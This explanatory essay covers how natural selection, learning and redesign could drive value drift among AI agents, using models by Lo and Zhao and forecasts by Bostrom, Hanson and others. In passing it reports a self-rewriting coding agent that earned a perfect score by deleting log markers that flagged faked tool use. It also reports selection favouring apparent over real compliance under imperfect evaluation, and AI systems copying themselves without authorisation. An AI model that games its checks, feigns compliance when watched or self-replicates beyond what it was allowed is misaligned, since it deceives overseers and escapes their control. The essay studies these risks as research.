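# Natural selection among artificial agents: whether it would speed up value drift, and how governance could counter it

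## What do natural selection and value drift mean for artificial agents?

Natural selection is change in a population that occurs because some heritable variants leave more copies than others. Biologists developed the idea to explain living things, but it doesn't depend on genes or cells, and a growing literature applies it to artificial agents, which are software systems that pursue goals by acting. These include present AI agents, which write code or make purchases for their users, and the emulated human minds that some futurists expect. People copy such agents, alter them, and keep or drop them according to how well they perform, and agents have begun to do some of this work themselves. A population with this kind of turnover can evolve, and the values its members act on may evolve too.

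Value drift is the movement of agents' values away from their starting point, whatever the cause. Several writers argue that natural selection would work far faster among artificial agents than among animals or human societies, and that it would move the agents' values away from the ones their makers chose. Some conclude that only worldwide rules on copying and competition could prevent this. Others reply that developers still decide which systems spread, or that such rules might bring dangers of their own.

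### The three conditions

The evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin reduced natural selection to three conditions, which Hendrycks (2023) applies to AI in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*. First, individuals must vary. Second, later individuals must resemble the earlier ones they derive from, which is a loose sense of inheritance that Hendrycks prefers to call "retention". Third, the variants must differ in fitness, the rate at which a variant multiplies in a given environment. When all three conditions hold, the make-up of the population changes whether or not anyone intends it.

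Of the conditions for natural selection, inheritance is the easiest to find among artificial agents. A deployed model runs as many identical copies. Developers also make new models by fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on new data, so the child starts from its parent's parameters. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) describes these models as a family tree, with a pretrained model at the root and exactly one parent for every other model. A lineage is a branch of this tree, made up of an agent and the copies and modified successors that descend from it. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) traced families among 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, a public repository, and found that models in the same family tend to share more traits than models in different families.

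The ancestry of AI models does not always form a simple tree. In distillation, a developer trains one model on the outputs of another, which passes on behaviour but not parameters, and the two models may belong to rival companies. A model fine-tuned from one model and distilled from another has, in effect, two parents. Even a model that developers train from scratch usually takes over architectures, datasets and training environments from its predecessors. Hendrycks counts this as retention too, since the condition requires only some similarity.

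Variation enters at the same points. *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (2026) lists the mixing of training data, new fine-tuning objectives, and adjustments based on human ratings of a model's answers. Users add more variation when they set goals and limits for their own agents. In one of Hendrycks's illustrations, a less scrupulous company replaces the instruction "don't break the law" with "don't get caught breaking the law".

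Lo and Zhao (2026) write in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* that AI lineages compete for computing power, capital and attention. A model that scores well on benchmarks attracts funding and users, and developers then build more successors on it. Measuring a lineage's fitness by its offspring requires defining an individual. Lo and Zhao define an individual as a fixed amount of computing power, enough to run one copy of a reference model, and a generation as one cycle of training and deployment, roughly three months to a year. By this definition, a lineage can multiply simply because customers run more of it.

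Natural selection may not require reproduction. *A niche construction-based approach to evolution by natural selection without reproduction* (2026) presents simulations as proof that selection can change a population whose members never reproduce. The analogue in AI would be an agent that nobody retires, whose share of the population grows as other agents disappear.

### One generation of selection, with numbers

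How fast a variant spreads follows from simple bookkeeping. Multiply the number of agents in each lineage by that lineage's fitness to get its numbers in the next generation, then divide by the new total. The result is the replicator rule:

new share = old share × fitness ÷ mean fitness

Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, build their model of two competing lineages on this accounting.

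Suppose 1,000 agents operate in a market. Of these, 900 are strict and never break the law, while 100 are permissive and break it when they expect to get away with it. The permissive agents earn somewhat more, so each leaves three copies in the next generation, while each strict agent leaves two. The average agent leaves 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 3 = 2.1 copies, so the permissive share rises from 10 per cent to 0.1 × 3 ÷ 2.1, or about 14.3 per cent. After a second generation it is 20 per cent. The ratio of permissive to strict agents grows by half each generation, so permissive agents are in the majority after six generations and make up more than 99 per cent after seventeen.

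Only relative fitness matters here. If the market has room for just 1,000 agents, the shares are the same, with 143 permissive agents and 857 strict ones after the first generation. The population's values shifted even though no agent changed its values and every strict agent produced strict copies. This simplified calculation holds fitness constant, whereas a real advantage may shrink once courts or customers respond. It also only changes the proportions of variants that already exist.

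### Four causes of value drift

Values can shift by chance as well as through selection between lineages. Biologists call random changes in the shares of variants genetic drift, and the term is also used where there are no genes. Drift occurs in the Moran process, a standard model that *Representational capacity shapes both the “whether” and “how” of social learning* (2026) adapts for its simulations. At each step, a randomly chosen individual dies and a newborn replaces it. The model chooses the newborn's parent with probability proportional to fitness. If all individuals are equally fit and a variant has share *x*, that share has a probability of *x*(1 − *x*) of rising at a given step and the same probability of falling. The share still changes at random, and without new mutations the variant eventually either disappears or takes over the whole population.

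Genetic drift is stronger in smaller populations. It could be strong among artificial agents even when many copies are running, because those copies may descend from only a few base models. If one developer went bankrupt, the values of the whole population could shift for reasons unrelated to how fit those values were.

A lineage can also change when an agent learns a habit from its users or further training and its successors inherit it. Biologists call this inheritance of acquired traits Lamarckian. Lo and Zhao model it separately from Darwinian selection in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* because it can change a population even when every lineage is equally fit.

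The remaining cause is deliberate redesign. Developers may retrain a model to give it different priorities, or an agent may rewrite itself. Lo and Zhao call the second case agent-directed evolution, in which the agent generates variants of itself, evaluates them and keeps the best. The variants compete, as in natural selection, but an evaluator chooses among them by its own criterion before any have multiplied. Redesign is also the only cause that people can readily use to reverse drift, by retraining a lineage towards the values it has lost.

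The term "value drift" covers all four because it names an outcome and is silent about the cause. Only selection between lineages is natural selection, since only there do values move because their bearers leave more copies. The Price equation, a general result in evolutionary theory, makes the separation exact. Write *z* for a trait, *w* for the number of copies an individual leaves, and Δ*z* for the difference between an individual and its copies. Then

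change in average *z* = Cov(*w*, *z*) ÷ mean *w* + average of (*w* × Δ*z*) ÷ mean *w*

The first term, a covariance, measures how closely the trait is associated with the number of copies an agent leaves. The second measures how much copies differ from their originals, so it includes the effects of learning and redesign. The first term also includes genetic drift, because luck affects the number of copies too.

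If a strict agent in the market of 1,000 agents scores 1 and a permissive one scores 0, the average starts at 0.9 and the first term is −0.043, the fall already worked out. If fine-tuning also strips the constraint from one in twenty of the strict agents' copies, the second term is −0.043 too, and the strict share ends at 81.4 per cent. An auditor who saw only the fall from 90 to 81.4 per cent could not tell how much of it was due to selection, and a rule that equalised the number of copies would have prevented only about half of it. Field data raise the same difficulty. Laufer and colleagues found that licences on Hugging Face drift from restrictive towards permissive terms over successive generations of models, but people choose the licences, so the trend alone does not prove selection.

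### What agents want and what they do

Competition can change how agents behave without changing their values. An agent that negotiates contracts might prefer honest dealing but bluff because its rivals bluff and its owner would otherwise replace it. It would stop if they did. Competition can also change which values are common among agents, as when owners drop the honest negotiators and copy the ones that never cared about honesty. The contracts might look identical in both cases, but in the second, ending competition would not bring back honest dealing. Assadi makes this point about whole civilisations in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* Once competition has changed what the actors value, a later chance to halt it and choose freely comes too late, because they would choose according to the values it gave them.

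Selection acts on behaviour, so two agents that behave alike in every situation they meet have the same fitness even if their values differ. An agent that obeys a rule out of conviction has no advantage over one that obeys because it is being watched, as long as the watching continues. Much of the literature models only behaviour. In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, the heritable trait of a lineage is the probability that its members perform a service for humans to their own disadvantage, and Lo and Zhao find that strong penalties combined with imperfect evaluation can favour apparent compliance over real compliance. Hendrycks likewise means behaviour when he calls an AI system "selfish". His example is the lancet liver fluke, a parasite that has no intentions but drives an infected ant to the top of a blade of grass, where a grazing animal will eat it. A finding that selection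 has changed what agents do therefore needs further argument before it supports a conclusion about their values.

### Evolutionary futures and value erosion

Assadi defines an evolutionary future as one in which competition between actors takes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. The world must differ, lastingly and significantly, from what the dominant actors would have picked if they could. Competition alone is not enough, because people may set up markets or elections on purpose. A compromise that leaves every party a little dissatisfied also counts as chosen.

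Assadi's main historical example is the rise of farming. Farmers got more food from a given area than foragers, so their societies grew larger and tended to win when growing populations fought over land. Over thousands of years, foragers moved away, died or took up farming, until nearly everyone lived from agriculture. Yet early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than foragers. Nobody weighed up the two ways of life on behalf of humanity, and Stone Age technology would have made that impossible.

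Assadi offers this only as a plausible reading of the evidence, and what foragers would have chosen is a guess. But the example shows that such a future does not depend on natural selection alone. Some foragers died out, which fits the replicator rule, while others changed their own practices under pressure and took up farming. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who now works at Google DeepMind, describes the same two outcomes in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation. He says a fitter group puts pressure on the rest until they adopt its ways or lose their resources to it.

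Dafoe also supplied the second term, value erosion, for the loss of human values to competition. A developer in a race to build AI has a reason to trade safety for performance if it can, and Dafoe (2020), in *AI Governance*, generalises the point to any human value that stands in the way of competitive performance. He suggests that global economic competition may already be wearing down privacy and relative equality. In the long run, he argues, competition could spread forms of life, whether countries, companies or autonomous AIs, that lock in bad values. Later writers use "value erosion" for the permanent loss of much of the future's value through competition.

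The term "evolutionary future" describes how a future came about, not whether it is good. People may welcome such a future, as many today are glad that their ancestors farmed. "Value erosion" means that something of great worth has been permanently lost. An evolutionary future amounts to value erosion only if what competition favours falls far short of the best that was possible. Assadi considers such a shortfall plausible but unsettled.

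### A short history

The idea is nearly as old as Darwinism. The novelist Samuel Butler published "Darwin among the Machines" in 1863, and Lo and Zhao draw from it the hopeful conjecture that machines will treat people kindly because machines need people. In the late 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann showed that a machine could in principle build a copy of itself.

The physicist Doyne Farmer and the lawyer Alletta Belin (1991) predicted in *Artificial Life* that organisms designed by humans would appear within fifty to a hundred years, reproduce, and evolve very rapidly into something other than their initial form. Their closest existing example was the computer virus, which could copy itself but could not yet evolve without help. They noted that random changes almost always broke it, so useful variation had to come from human programmers.

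In the 1990s the economist Robin Hanson analysed what would happen to wages and populations if people could copy emulated minds. He also argued that colonists spreading through space without coordination might give way to those who used every resource to reproduce. In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom (2004) drew on such possibilities to warn that unguided evolution might eliminate everything people care about while intelligence and complexity kept growing. His remedy was a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making power at the highest level.

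Dafoe's 2020 essay brought the worry into the study of AI governance, and Hendrycks tied it to competition among the companies and militaries that build AI. In April 2026, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, two of them evolutionary biologists, took it up in a leading scientific journal. Their paper, *Evolvable AI threats of a new major transition in evolution*, distinguishes breeder scenarios, in which humans decide which variants reproduce, from ecosystem scenarios, in which variants spread by their own success. The philosopher Maarten Boudry objected that the paper overstated how close ecosystem scenarios are. *Reply to Boudry* (2026), by the same three researchers, pointed to AI systems that had already copied themselves without authorisation, but granted that this was "not yet a consequence of evolution".

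## Would selection act faster once most agents are artificial?

Several writers expect artificial agents to evolve far faster than people ever have. Agents that copy themselves in seconds could pass through many generations in a year, and competition within each generation could be harsher. But in the most detailed formal comparison so far, most of the extra speed comes from learning and deliberate search, and natural selection often plays a smaller role than before.

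### The factors of the selection rate

How much selection changes a population in a year depends on the heritable variation in it, the size of the fitness differences and the number of generations that pass. Suppose a variant has a share *x* of the population and an advantage *s* over its rivals in log growth per generation. Log growth is the natural logarithm of the factor by which a lineage multiplies, so an advantage of 0.05 means about 5 per cent more copies. If *g* generations pass in a year and *s* is small, the replicator rule gives

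yearly change in share ≈ *g* × *s* × *x*(1 − *x*)

The term *x*(1 − *x*) measures variation. It is zero when every agent has the trait or none does, and largest when half of them have it. Selection is also slower when inheritance is imperfect. If copies keep only half of the difference between their originals, selection is about half as fast.

If a variant has an advantage of *s*, the natural logarithm of its ratio to the rest of the population rises by *s* every generation. For the variant to grow from 1 per cent of the population to 99 per cent, the ratio must go from 1:99 to 99:1, so its logarithm must rise by 9.19. With an advantage of 0.05, this takes about 184 generations. How long that is in calendar time depends entirely on the length of a generation.

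| Length of a generation | Time for 184 generations |
|---|---|
| 28 years, as in people | about 5,150 years |
| 1 year | 184 years |
| 3 months | 46 years |
| 1 week | about 3.5 years |
| 1 day | about 6 months |

The rows for three months and one year match the cycle of training and deployment that Lo and Zhao count as one generation of AI models. At that pace, selection would run 28 to 112 times faster than in people, but a trait with a 5 per cent advantage would still take decades to spread. The figure of six months in the last row applies only if agents are replaced every day.

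Fast copying doesn't guarantee such a turnover. For selection, a generation lasts until differences in performance have produced differences in the number of copies. If the owners of trading agents compare results once a quarter and copy the best, a generation lasts a quarter, even though each copy takes a second to make. Larger advantages shorten the process in proportion. At an advantage of 0.5, about 18 generations would be enough.

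### Copying and income

Bostrom gives the main reason to expect short generations, which is that emulated minds and other AI systems could reproduce almost instantly. Each copy would be identical to an adult original, so it would have no childhood. A human couple can have only about one child a year, and the child takes around a decade and a half to reach sexual maturity. Human population growth is also limited now because people want sex, love and children to bring up, but few want as many descendants as possible. Bostrom suggests that a population of AI systems might double in days or less. At one doubling a day, a single agent would have more than a billion copies after a month.

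No economy could keep growing as fast as artificial agents could copy themselves. Average income has risen over the past two centuries because output grew faster than population, but Bostrom regards this as a passing phase. Once copies multiply faster than the resources to run them, income per copy falls to subsistence, the level at which agents can no longer afford to reproduce often. A welfare programme that guaranteed every copy a minimum income would soon go bankrupt. Expansion into space would not help for long, because even if a civilisation spread in all directions at the speed of light, its resources would grow only polynomially, while unchecked copying is exponential.

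The fall in income would also make fitness differences larger. In a rich society, people with habits that cost them money still survive and have children. At subsistence, an agent that spends even a little on anything unproductive may fail to pay for the computers it runs on. In *Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds*, Hanson likewise expects selection pressures on digital minds to be far stronger than those on people today. In his forecast, wages fall to subsistence only if regulation allows unlimited copying.

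However, rapid doubling cannot last. Once the computers are full, a new copy has to displace an old one, and the length of a generation depends on how quickly computing power passes from one variant to another rather than on the doubling time. Generations could still be very short, but Bostrom's argument supports harsh selection in the long run better than it supports generations of a day.

Selection on people is slow more because children inherit traits loosely than because fitness differences are weak. Bostrom cites data in which university-educated women had 35 per cent lower reproductive fitness than women with less than seven years of schooling, a gap of 0.43 in log growth per generation. If daughters inherited their mothers' level of schooling exactly, the less educated group would go from 1 per cent to 99 per cent in about 21 generations, or 600 years. But they don't, and schooling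 has spread despite the gap. Parents pass on their attitudes almost as loosely. Copies of an AI agent inherit all its parameters, so selection can act on the full difference between lineages, although perfect copying also means that no new variants arise by accident.

### Acquired traits and design

Farmer and Belin predicted that artificial organisms would evolve very rapidly because of how new variants would arise among them. They began by comparing biological evolution with human culture. In biological evolution, changes arise by random mutation, and children do not inherit the strength or knowledge their parents acquired. In culture, people teach what they have learned and often invent on purpose. Farmer and Belin credited these two differences for the pace of cultural change, which took humanity from early language to landing on the moon in perhaps fifty thousand years.

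Farmer and Belin thought culture was limited because the human brain stays much the same and can absorb only so much. Artificial organisms would not have this limit. Their genetic material would be a computer file, easy to read and modify, so their bodies and brains could change as fast as ideas do. Farmer and Belin illustrated the difference with a giraffe. The French naturalist Lamarck thought that a giraffe's stretching would lengthen its offspring's necks. An artificial giraffe would instead decide that longer necks would be useful and engineer them into its offspring.

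They expected humans to do the engineering at first, for commercial reasons, much as carmakers revise their blueprints. The organisms would take control of it as they became intelligent enough to modify themselves. If artificial life eventually became dominant, the global rate of evolution would jump again, roughly as much as it did with the arrival of culture.

Each step in this argument concerns how new traits arise and are passed on. Farmer and Belin predicted faster evolution, in a sense that includes learning and redesign, but gave no reason to expect faster selection among the resulting variants. An update can even change a population without selection. When a company sends an improvement to every copy of an agent it runs, the whole population changes in a day, though no variant has reproduced more than another.

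Learning can also speed up selection, even if nobody inherits what was learned. *How Learning Can Guide Evolution* (Hinton and Nowlan, 1987) showed that organisms able to learn evolved much faster than organisms that could not. An organism born with almost the right combination of genes can make up the difference by learning, which gives it an advantage over organisms born further from that combination. Without learning, only the complete combination would help, so selection could not favor organisms that came close.

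### A model of three kinds of evolution

In *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, Lo and Zhao put Farmer and Belin's prediction into mathematical form. Every individual in their model chooses between two actions, *a* and *b*. In each generation, the environment favours *a* with probability *p*. If it does, all who chose *a* leave the same number of offspring and all who chose *b* leave none; otherwise the reverse happens. Members of a lineage inherit the same probability *f* of choosing *a*.

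The behaviour that maximises long-run growth is *f* = *p*, so a lineage should divide its members between the actions in proportion to each action's chance of success. A lineage that always picked the likelier action would do best until the first time the other one paid, and would then die out. Any other behaviour costs growth, and Lo and Zhao call the loss growth regret:

growth regret = *p* log(*p*/*f*) + (1 − *p*) log((1 − *p*)/(1 − *f*))

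This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure in information theory of how far one probability distribution is from another. Near the optimum, it grows with the square of the error, so a lineage twice as far off loses about four times as much.

The environment then changes once, permanently, and the best behaviour moves from an old value of *p* to a new one. A small part of the population, the adapted lineage, already happens to follow the new optimum, while the rest still follow the old one. Lo and Zhao ask how quickly the whole population's growth regret shrinks under each of three mechanisms.

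Under Darwinian evolution, behaviour never changes within a lineage, so the population improves only because the adapted lineage outgrows the other. Under Lamarckian evolution, the other lineage also learns, closing a fixed fraction λ of its remaining distance to the new optimum in each generation and passing the gain on. Agent-directed evolution adds a search before learning. Each of the agent's *n* variants closes a random fraction of the distance, between zero and a maximum ρ, and an external evaluator picks the best. Lo and Zhao call ρ the difficulty parameter, but a higher value means an easier problem. At ρ = 1, a single variant can land almost on the optimum.

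Each mechanism has an adaptation rate, the long-run exponential rate at which growth regret falls per generation. In one example, the optimum moves from 0.5 to 0.8, with λ = 0.3, ten variants and ρ = 1. The growth regret of the old behaviour in the new environment, which Lo and Zhao write as Δ, is then 0.8 log(1.6) + 0.2 log(0.4) = 0.193. The three adaptation rates follow from Δ and the other settings.

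| Mechanism | Adaptation rate | Value here | Fall in regret per generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darwinian | 2Δ | 0.39 | 32% |
| Lamarckian | −2 log(1 − λ) | 0.71 | 51% |
| Agent-directed | Lamarckian rate + 2(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/10) | 6.6 | 99.9% |

Agent-directed evolution removes nearly all of the regret in one generation, while Darwinian evolution at its long-run rate takes about twelve generations to remove 99 per cent of it.

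Darwinian evolution also starts slowly when the adapted lineage is rare, because the lineage has to grow for a long time before it noticeably changes the average. Lo and Zhao call this delay the seed penalty. In this example, each tenfold reduction in the lineage's initial share adds about twelve generations. If no individual has the right behaviour at the start, the population never adapts, because the model leaves out mutation. The other two mechanisms have no seed penalty, since the maladapted majority can improve without being replaced.

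Lo and Zhao also ran 200,000 simulations of a milder change, from 0.4 to 0.6, with one individual in 10,000 adapted at the start, λ = 0.1 and ρ = 0.5. The Darwinian population took 125 generations to bring its growth regret down to 10 per cent of the initial level and about 145 to bring it down to 1 per cent. The Lamarckian population reached 1 per cent in 22 generations, and agents that tried a single variant per generation reached it in 6.2.

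Each additional variant adds less to the gain from search. Lo and Zhao mention OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow, in which roughly 10,000 agents searched in parallel for about 88 hours. By their formula, going from ten variants to 10,000 would slightly more than triple the gain from search, even at ρ = 1. On harder problems the gain has a ceiling. With ρ = 0.5, the agent-directed rate in the example above could not exceed 2.1 with any number of variants. These rates are per generation, and each generation takes longer if the agent has to test its variants one after another, so trying fewer may work better when time is short.

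The size of the advantage depends on assumptions that favour directed search. Every variant in the model moves towards the optimum, so search never makes an agent worse, and the evaluator always identifies the best candidate. The Darwinian population gets no mutations. A fairer comparison would let directed search sometimes fail and include random mutations in the Darwinian population, some of them beneficial. Directed search would probably still be faster in many cases, but the gap between rates of 6.6 and 0.39 is due as much to the model's set-up as to evolution.

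### Why selection weakens

The ranking in Lo and Zhao's model holds only when learning is effective enough. Lamarckian evolution is faster than Darwinian in the long run if λ > 1 − e^−Δ, where the right-hand side is the proportion of its growth per generation that a lineage typically loses by keeping the old behaviour. In the example above, that proportion is 17.5 per cent and learning closes 30 per cent of the distance, so Lamarckian evolution is faster. Agent-directed evolution is always faster than Lamarckian.

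When learning is slower than this, it delays the population's adaptation. In the simulations with λ = 0.01, Lamarckian evolution took 223 generations to reach the 1 per cent mark, against 145 for Darwinian evolution, which involved no learning. This happens because selection depends on differences between lineages, and learning reduces them. As the maladapted lineage learns, it loses members to its rival more slowly. Without learning, it would have been replaced, but instead it survives with behaviour that is still slightly wrong.

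The example from 0.5 to 0.8 shows that selection may replace hardly any agents even when Lamarckian evolution makes the population adapt many times faster. Suppose the adapted lineage starts at 1 per cent of the population. Under Darwinian evolution, its advantage stays at 0.193 per generation, and it reaches 99 per cent after about 48 generations. Under Lamarckian evolution, its advantage almost halves in the first generation and keeps shrinking. The advantage totals only about 0.4 over all future generations, so the lineage typically ends at around 1.5 per cent, or about 1.2 per cent with ten variants per generation.

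In this model, then, the claim that selection would speed up is wrong as it stands, although the population's behaviour does change much faster. If copying were limited, the agents would go on changing themselves at nearly the same rate. Only a limit on learning or search would slow them down.

### When agents aim at the wrong target

Selection stays strong if learning and search move agents toward something other than the fittest behaviour. Lo and Zhao examine a version of their model in which the evaluator has the wrong target. The agents approach that target as quickly as they would the right one, and they reach it sooner when there are more variants. They do well by the evaluator's measure, but their growth regret stops falling at a level above zero, and further search cannot reduce it.

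Lo and Zhao cite the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system of coding agents that rewrite themselves. The agents' score depended partly on markers in a log that showed when an agent had only pretended to use a tool. One descendant earned a perfect score by removing the markers.

Selection can correct such errors in the model because it acts on actual results. The lineage that had the right behaviour from the start keeps its advantage and slowly takes over. If the evaluator's target is 0.7 and the true optimum is 0.8, that advantage is 0.026 per generation. The agents converge on the wrong target at a rate of 6.6, while the population's true regret falls at a rate of 0.05, about 130 times slower. The smaller the evaluator's error, the longer the correction takes.

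But "right" in this model means whatever leaves the most offspring. Lo and Zhao treat the evaluator's target as a mistake, yet the same mathematics applies if developers choose 0.7 on purpose, to make agents hold back from something the market rewards. Selection then works against the developers' choice, and the faster search cannot remove that pressure because the search itself keeps the agents at 0.7. A rival lineage at 0.8 would grow from 1 per cent to 99 per cent of the population in about 357 generations, which is 89 years at four generations a year and just under a year at one generation a day.

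Selection matters most for value drift when makers hold their agents to a different standard from the market's. Selection then acts at full strength for as long as the two standards differ, provided that a fitter rival exists and nobody stops it from spreading. If agents instead improve themselves by the market's standard, they change quickly and selection adds little further change.

### Technological change as an interruption

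All these calculations assume that the same variant stays the fittest long enough to complete a sweep, meaning to spread through the whole population. Assadi doubts that this has been true in recent history. A practice may be advantageous at one level of technology and useless at the next, and technology has changed too quickly for selection to finish a sweep. Assadi thinks this helps to explain why choice and imitation appear to shape the modern world more than selection does. If technological change slows down or stops, selection may resume.

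Artificial agents could shorten both the length of a generation and the time between changes in the environment. How far a variant spreads depends on how many generations fit between one change and the next. Suppose a variant has an advantage of 0.05 per generation that lasts for ten years. Humans would not complete a single generation in that time. Agents with four generations a year would complete 40, and the variant would rise from 1 per cent to about 7 per cent. With a generation a day, it would take over completely. But agents that reproduce daily might also transform their own economy, which Hanson thinks could double every few months or faster. If the advantage lasted only a month, the variant would reach just over 4 per cent before conditions changed.

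Rapid change favours learning and search even more, because an agent that can redesign itself in one generation can keep up as the best design changes. Rapid change gives less protection against traits that are useful under almost any technology. For example, an agent that is good at obtaining computing power would probably keep that advantage as technology changes, and selection for this ability could continue uninterrupted.

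### Is AI special?

Hanson accepts that change would be faster but denies that AI creates a new kind of problem. In his 2012 comment on *Intelligence Explosion*, a chapter by Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon about the risks of advanced AI, he argued that their worries follow from accelerating change in general. Human capacities have grown ever faster, and values have changed faster whenever capacities did. Each generation therefore lives to see more of its descendants' values and dislikes more of what it sees. On this view, it hardly matters whether the descendants are machines or "biological meat".

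Hanson supports this with the range of values that people have already adopted. Farmers, he writes in *How Culturally Plastic?*, took up marriage, property, war and inequality, and had much less art, leisure and travel, all contrary to what foragers valued. A forager might reasonably have doubted that any human would live like that, and farmers would have found a world of elected leaders and little religion hard to believe. Hanson concludes that human culture is plastic enough to reach very distant values without AI, and that emulated minds would inherit this plasticity. Other AI systems could in principle hold any values, but he expects them, at least for a while, to take on social roles close to human ones.

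Ben Garfinkel, the researcher who supervised Assadi's paper, agrees with much of this. He holds that no generation has really chosen the future, and that technological and economic change has transformed societies more than value drift has. But he thinks human biology strongly biases people towards certain values, even if it does not fix them, and AI systems need not share those biases. Anyone who fears that future agents will have very different and bad values therefore has good reason to focus on AI. Garfinkel adds that people may have no less freedom to choose the outcome than foragers had, yet the outcome could still be much worse by present standards than farming was by the foragers' standards.

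Garfinkel's argument is stronger on this point. Foragers and farmers lived very differently, but both loved their children and feared pain, and cultural change never removed those traits. Hanson's examples show that values can change a lot within human limits, but he grants that AI systems other than emulated minds have no such limits in principle. He bases his reassurance on these systems' social roles, which competition among agents could change.

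The two also measure speed differently. Hanson suggests judging drift among digital minds relative to their overall rate of change, and sees no reason why their cultures should drift much faster than human ones by that standard. He would accept roughly the kind and amount of value change that people would have gone through anyway, even if digital minds got there sooner. In *AI Solution to Cultural Drift?* he welcomes strong selection among AIs. He believes that human cultures now drift away from what helps them survive, and that capitalism among AIs might stop this.

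For people who share the world with these agents, however, the speed of change in calendar time matters. A reader commenting on *Robin Hanson and I talk about AI risk* argues that value drift may not be specific to AI, but that AI makes it urgent because everything changes faster. Someone who lives another fifty years alongside agents with one-year generations will see fifty generations of them, as many as humans go through in 1,400 years. If the agents' generations last a day, the same person will see more than 18,000, which is more than our species has gone through since it began.

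## Which values would competition among artificial agents favour?

Forecasting which values competition would favour requires working out which agents would leave the most copies, and then what those agents would want. The second does not simply follow from the first, because selection acts on values only through behaviour. Bostrom, Hanson and Carl Shulman, a researcher on advanced AI, have made the most detailed forecasts, and they infer values from fitness in different ways.

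### Minds that outsource their functions

Bostrom illustrates his warning about unguided evolution with two futures. In one, emulated minds learn to separate their mental faculties and connect them to faculties from other minds. A mind no longer needs to do its own arithmetic, because a specialised firm does it better for a fee. Later it buys language skills too, and eventually it pays "executive modules" to read its goals and run its affairs. Modules that follow a common standard can work with more partners and earn more, so standards spread. Some minds may prefer to do everything themselves, like people who knit their own cardigans, but they are less efficient and lose out over time.

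The remaining economy may consist of single modules and vast networks of modules, with nothing in between that resembles a person. Bostrom compares the networks to companies and states, which are complex and powerful, though few people believe they are conscious in their own right. He fears that no conscious being would be left to enjoy the wealth. He doesn't object to machines replacing humans, since he thinks a mind made of silicon could matter as much as one made of neurons.

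This forecast assumes that human-like minds are not the most efficient arrangement and that efficient agents can do without consciousness. On the first assumption, Bostrom grants that modules might have to fit one another so closely that minds of roughly human size stay competitive, though he sees no compelling reason to count on it. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) questions the second in *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete*. He raises the possibility that any agent able to model itself and its surroundings may be conscious to some degree, in which case competition could not remove consciousness without also removing abilities that help agents compete. Carlsmith treats this as an open question and is less hopeful about pleasure and beauty.

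### Lives with nothing but work

In Bostrom's other scenario, the workers stay conscious, but they no longer joke, play, make music or fall in love. The fittest agents do endless repetitive work that raises output by a tiny fraction. Suppose an agent spends a tenth of its income on leisure that doesn't improve its work, so it can afford a tenth fewer copies of itself than its rivals can. Its lineage would shrink from 99 per cent of the population to 1 per cent in about 87 generations.

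Evolution produced creatures that dance and tell jokes, but this is poor evidence against the forecast. Bostrom argues that human tastes are out of evolutionary equilibrium, meaning that they no longer maximise the number of descendants in today's world. A man who wanted as many children as possible would donate to sperm banks as often as he could, and few men do. If technology and society stayed as they are, Bostrom expects that people would gradually evolve a direct desire for offspring or an instinctive aversion to birth control. Culture might change sooner. He cites the Hutterites, a Christian sect that opposes birth control, whose women have nine children on average. Emulated minds would start out with present human tastes in a very different world, where competition might not favour them.

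People already engaged in much seemingly useless behaviour in the Stone Age, so disequilibrium does not explain all of it. A common explanation is costly signalling. Only a fit peacock can maintain an extravagant tail, so the tail is reliable evidence of fitness. Human art or festivity may likewise advertise wit, wealth or strong allies. If artificial agents also had to prove their quality, art and play might survive for that purpose.

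Bostrom doubts that extravagant displays would preserve much of value among artificial agents. Much of the display in nature serves to attract mates, which agents that copy themselves don't need. Such agents may also have more efficient ways to prove their quality. Lenders already rely on bank statements more than on expensive watches, and an auditor might inspect a software agent directly. The displays that did survive might also be worthless in themselves. Rival chiefs of the Kwakiutl, a people of the American Northwest, for example, publicly destroyed vast amounts of their own wealth at potlatch ceremonies.

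The argument about auditing depends on how reliably auditors can read artificial minds. If they cannot do so reliably, costly signals remain useful. But agents would then favour whatever signals other agents found informative, and these might not include music or humour.

Bostrom also distinguishes dying out from becoming a smaller share of the population. Suppose agents with hobbies increase by 1 per cent a year and pure workers by 2 per cent, starting from equal numbers. After 500 years there are about 145 times as many hobbyists as at the start, but they make up less than 1 per cent of the population. Bostrom would still call this a disaster, because the workers would have used up resources that the hobbyists could have turned into good lives. He also questions whether the hobbyists could protect their property from the workers for ever.

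### Descendants who want descendants

Bostrom mentions a direct desire for offspring as one possible outcome of evolution. Hanson (2021) makes it his main prediction in *On Evolved Values*. He argues that evolution has always favoured creatures that have more descendants in the long run, but that human brains pursue this through a mess of habits and desires that people barely understand. With enough further evolution, he expects descendants who know, directly and abstractly, that they value having more descendants, because a simple, abstract goal is a better guide in varied and changing environments. For example, a desire for sex no longer reliably leads to children once contraceptives are available, but an agent that wanted descendants would notice the problem and change its behaviour.

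Hanson applies this prediction to both biological and artificial descendants, in any environment that allows enough selection. If crowds punish everyone who breaks their norms, selection favours agents that please the crowd, but they will do so as a means to more descendants. The prediction also holds if whole communities or work teams reproduce as units, because a team would then value its own reproduction and that of its parts. Selection favours generosity only if it leads to more descendants. If people reproduce less because they are building a useful bridge, they help civilisation now but leave fewer successors inclined to build bridges.

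Hanson allows that there may be many equilibria, and that in some of them maximising reproduction may also serve other values. For example, if customers hired only agents that loved their craft, such agents might multiply fastest. But he warns that the conditions for such an equilibrium may be hard to maintain for long, and that the equilibrium itself may drift towards other values.

The economists Rayo and Robson (2012) ask in *Biology and the Arguments of Utility* why evolution has not produced people who care only about offspring. They argue that evolutionary history has established that food is good for survival, while only the individual knows where the food is. An inborn taste for food combines the two, so individuals can seek food without having to work out that eating leads to descendants. Rayo and Robson also dispute the common view that the strength of a taste is proportional to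 its contribution to fitness. If they are right, even exact knowledge of what makes agents fit would not reveal how much those agents care about it.

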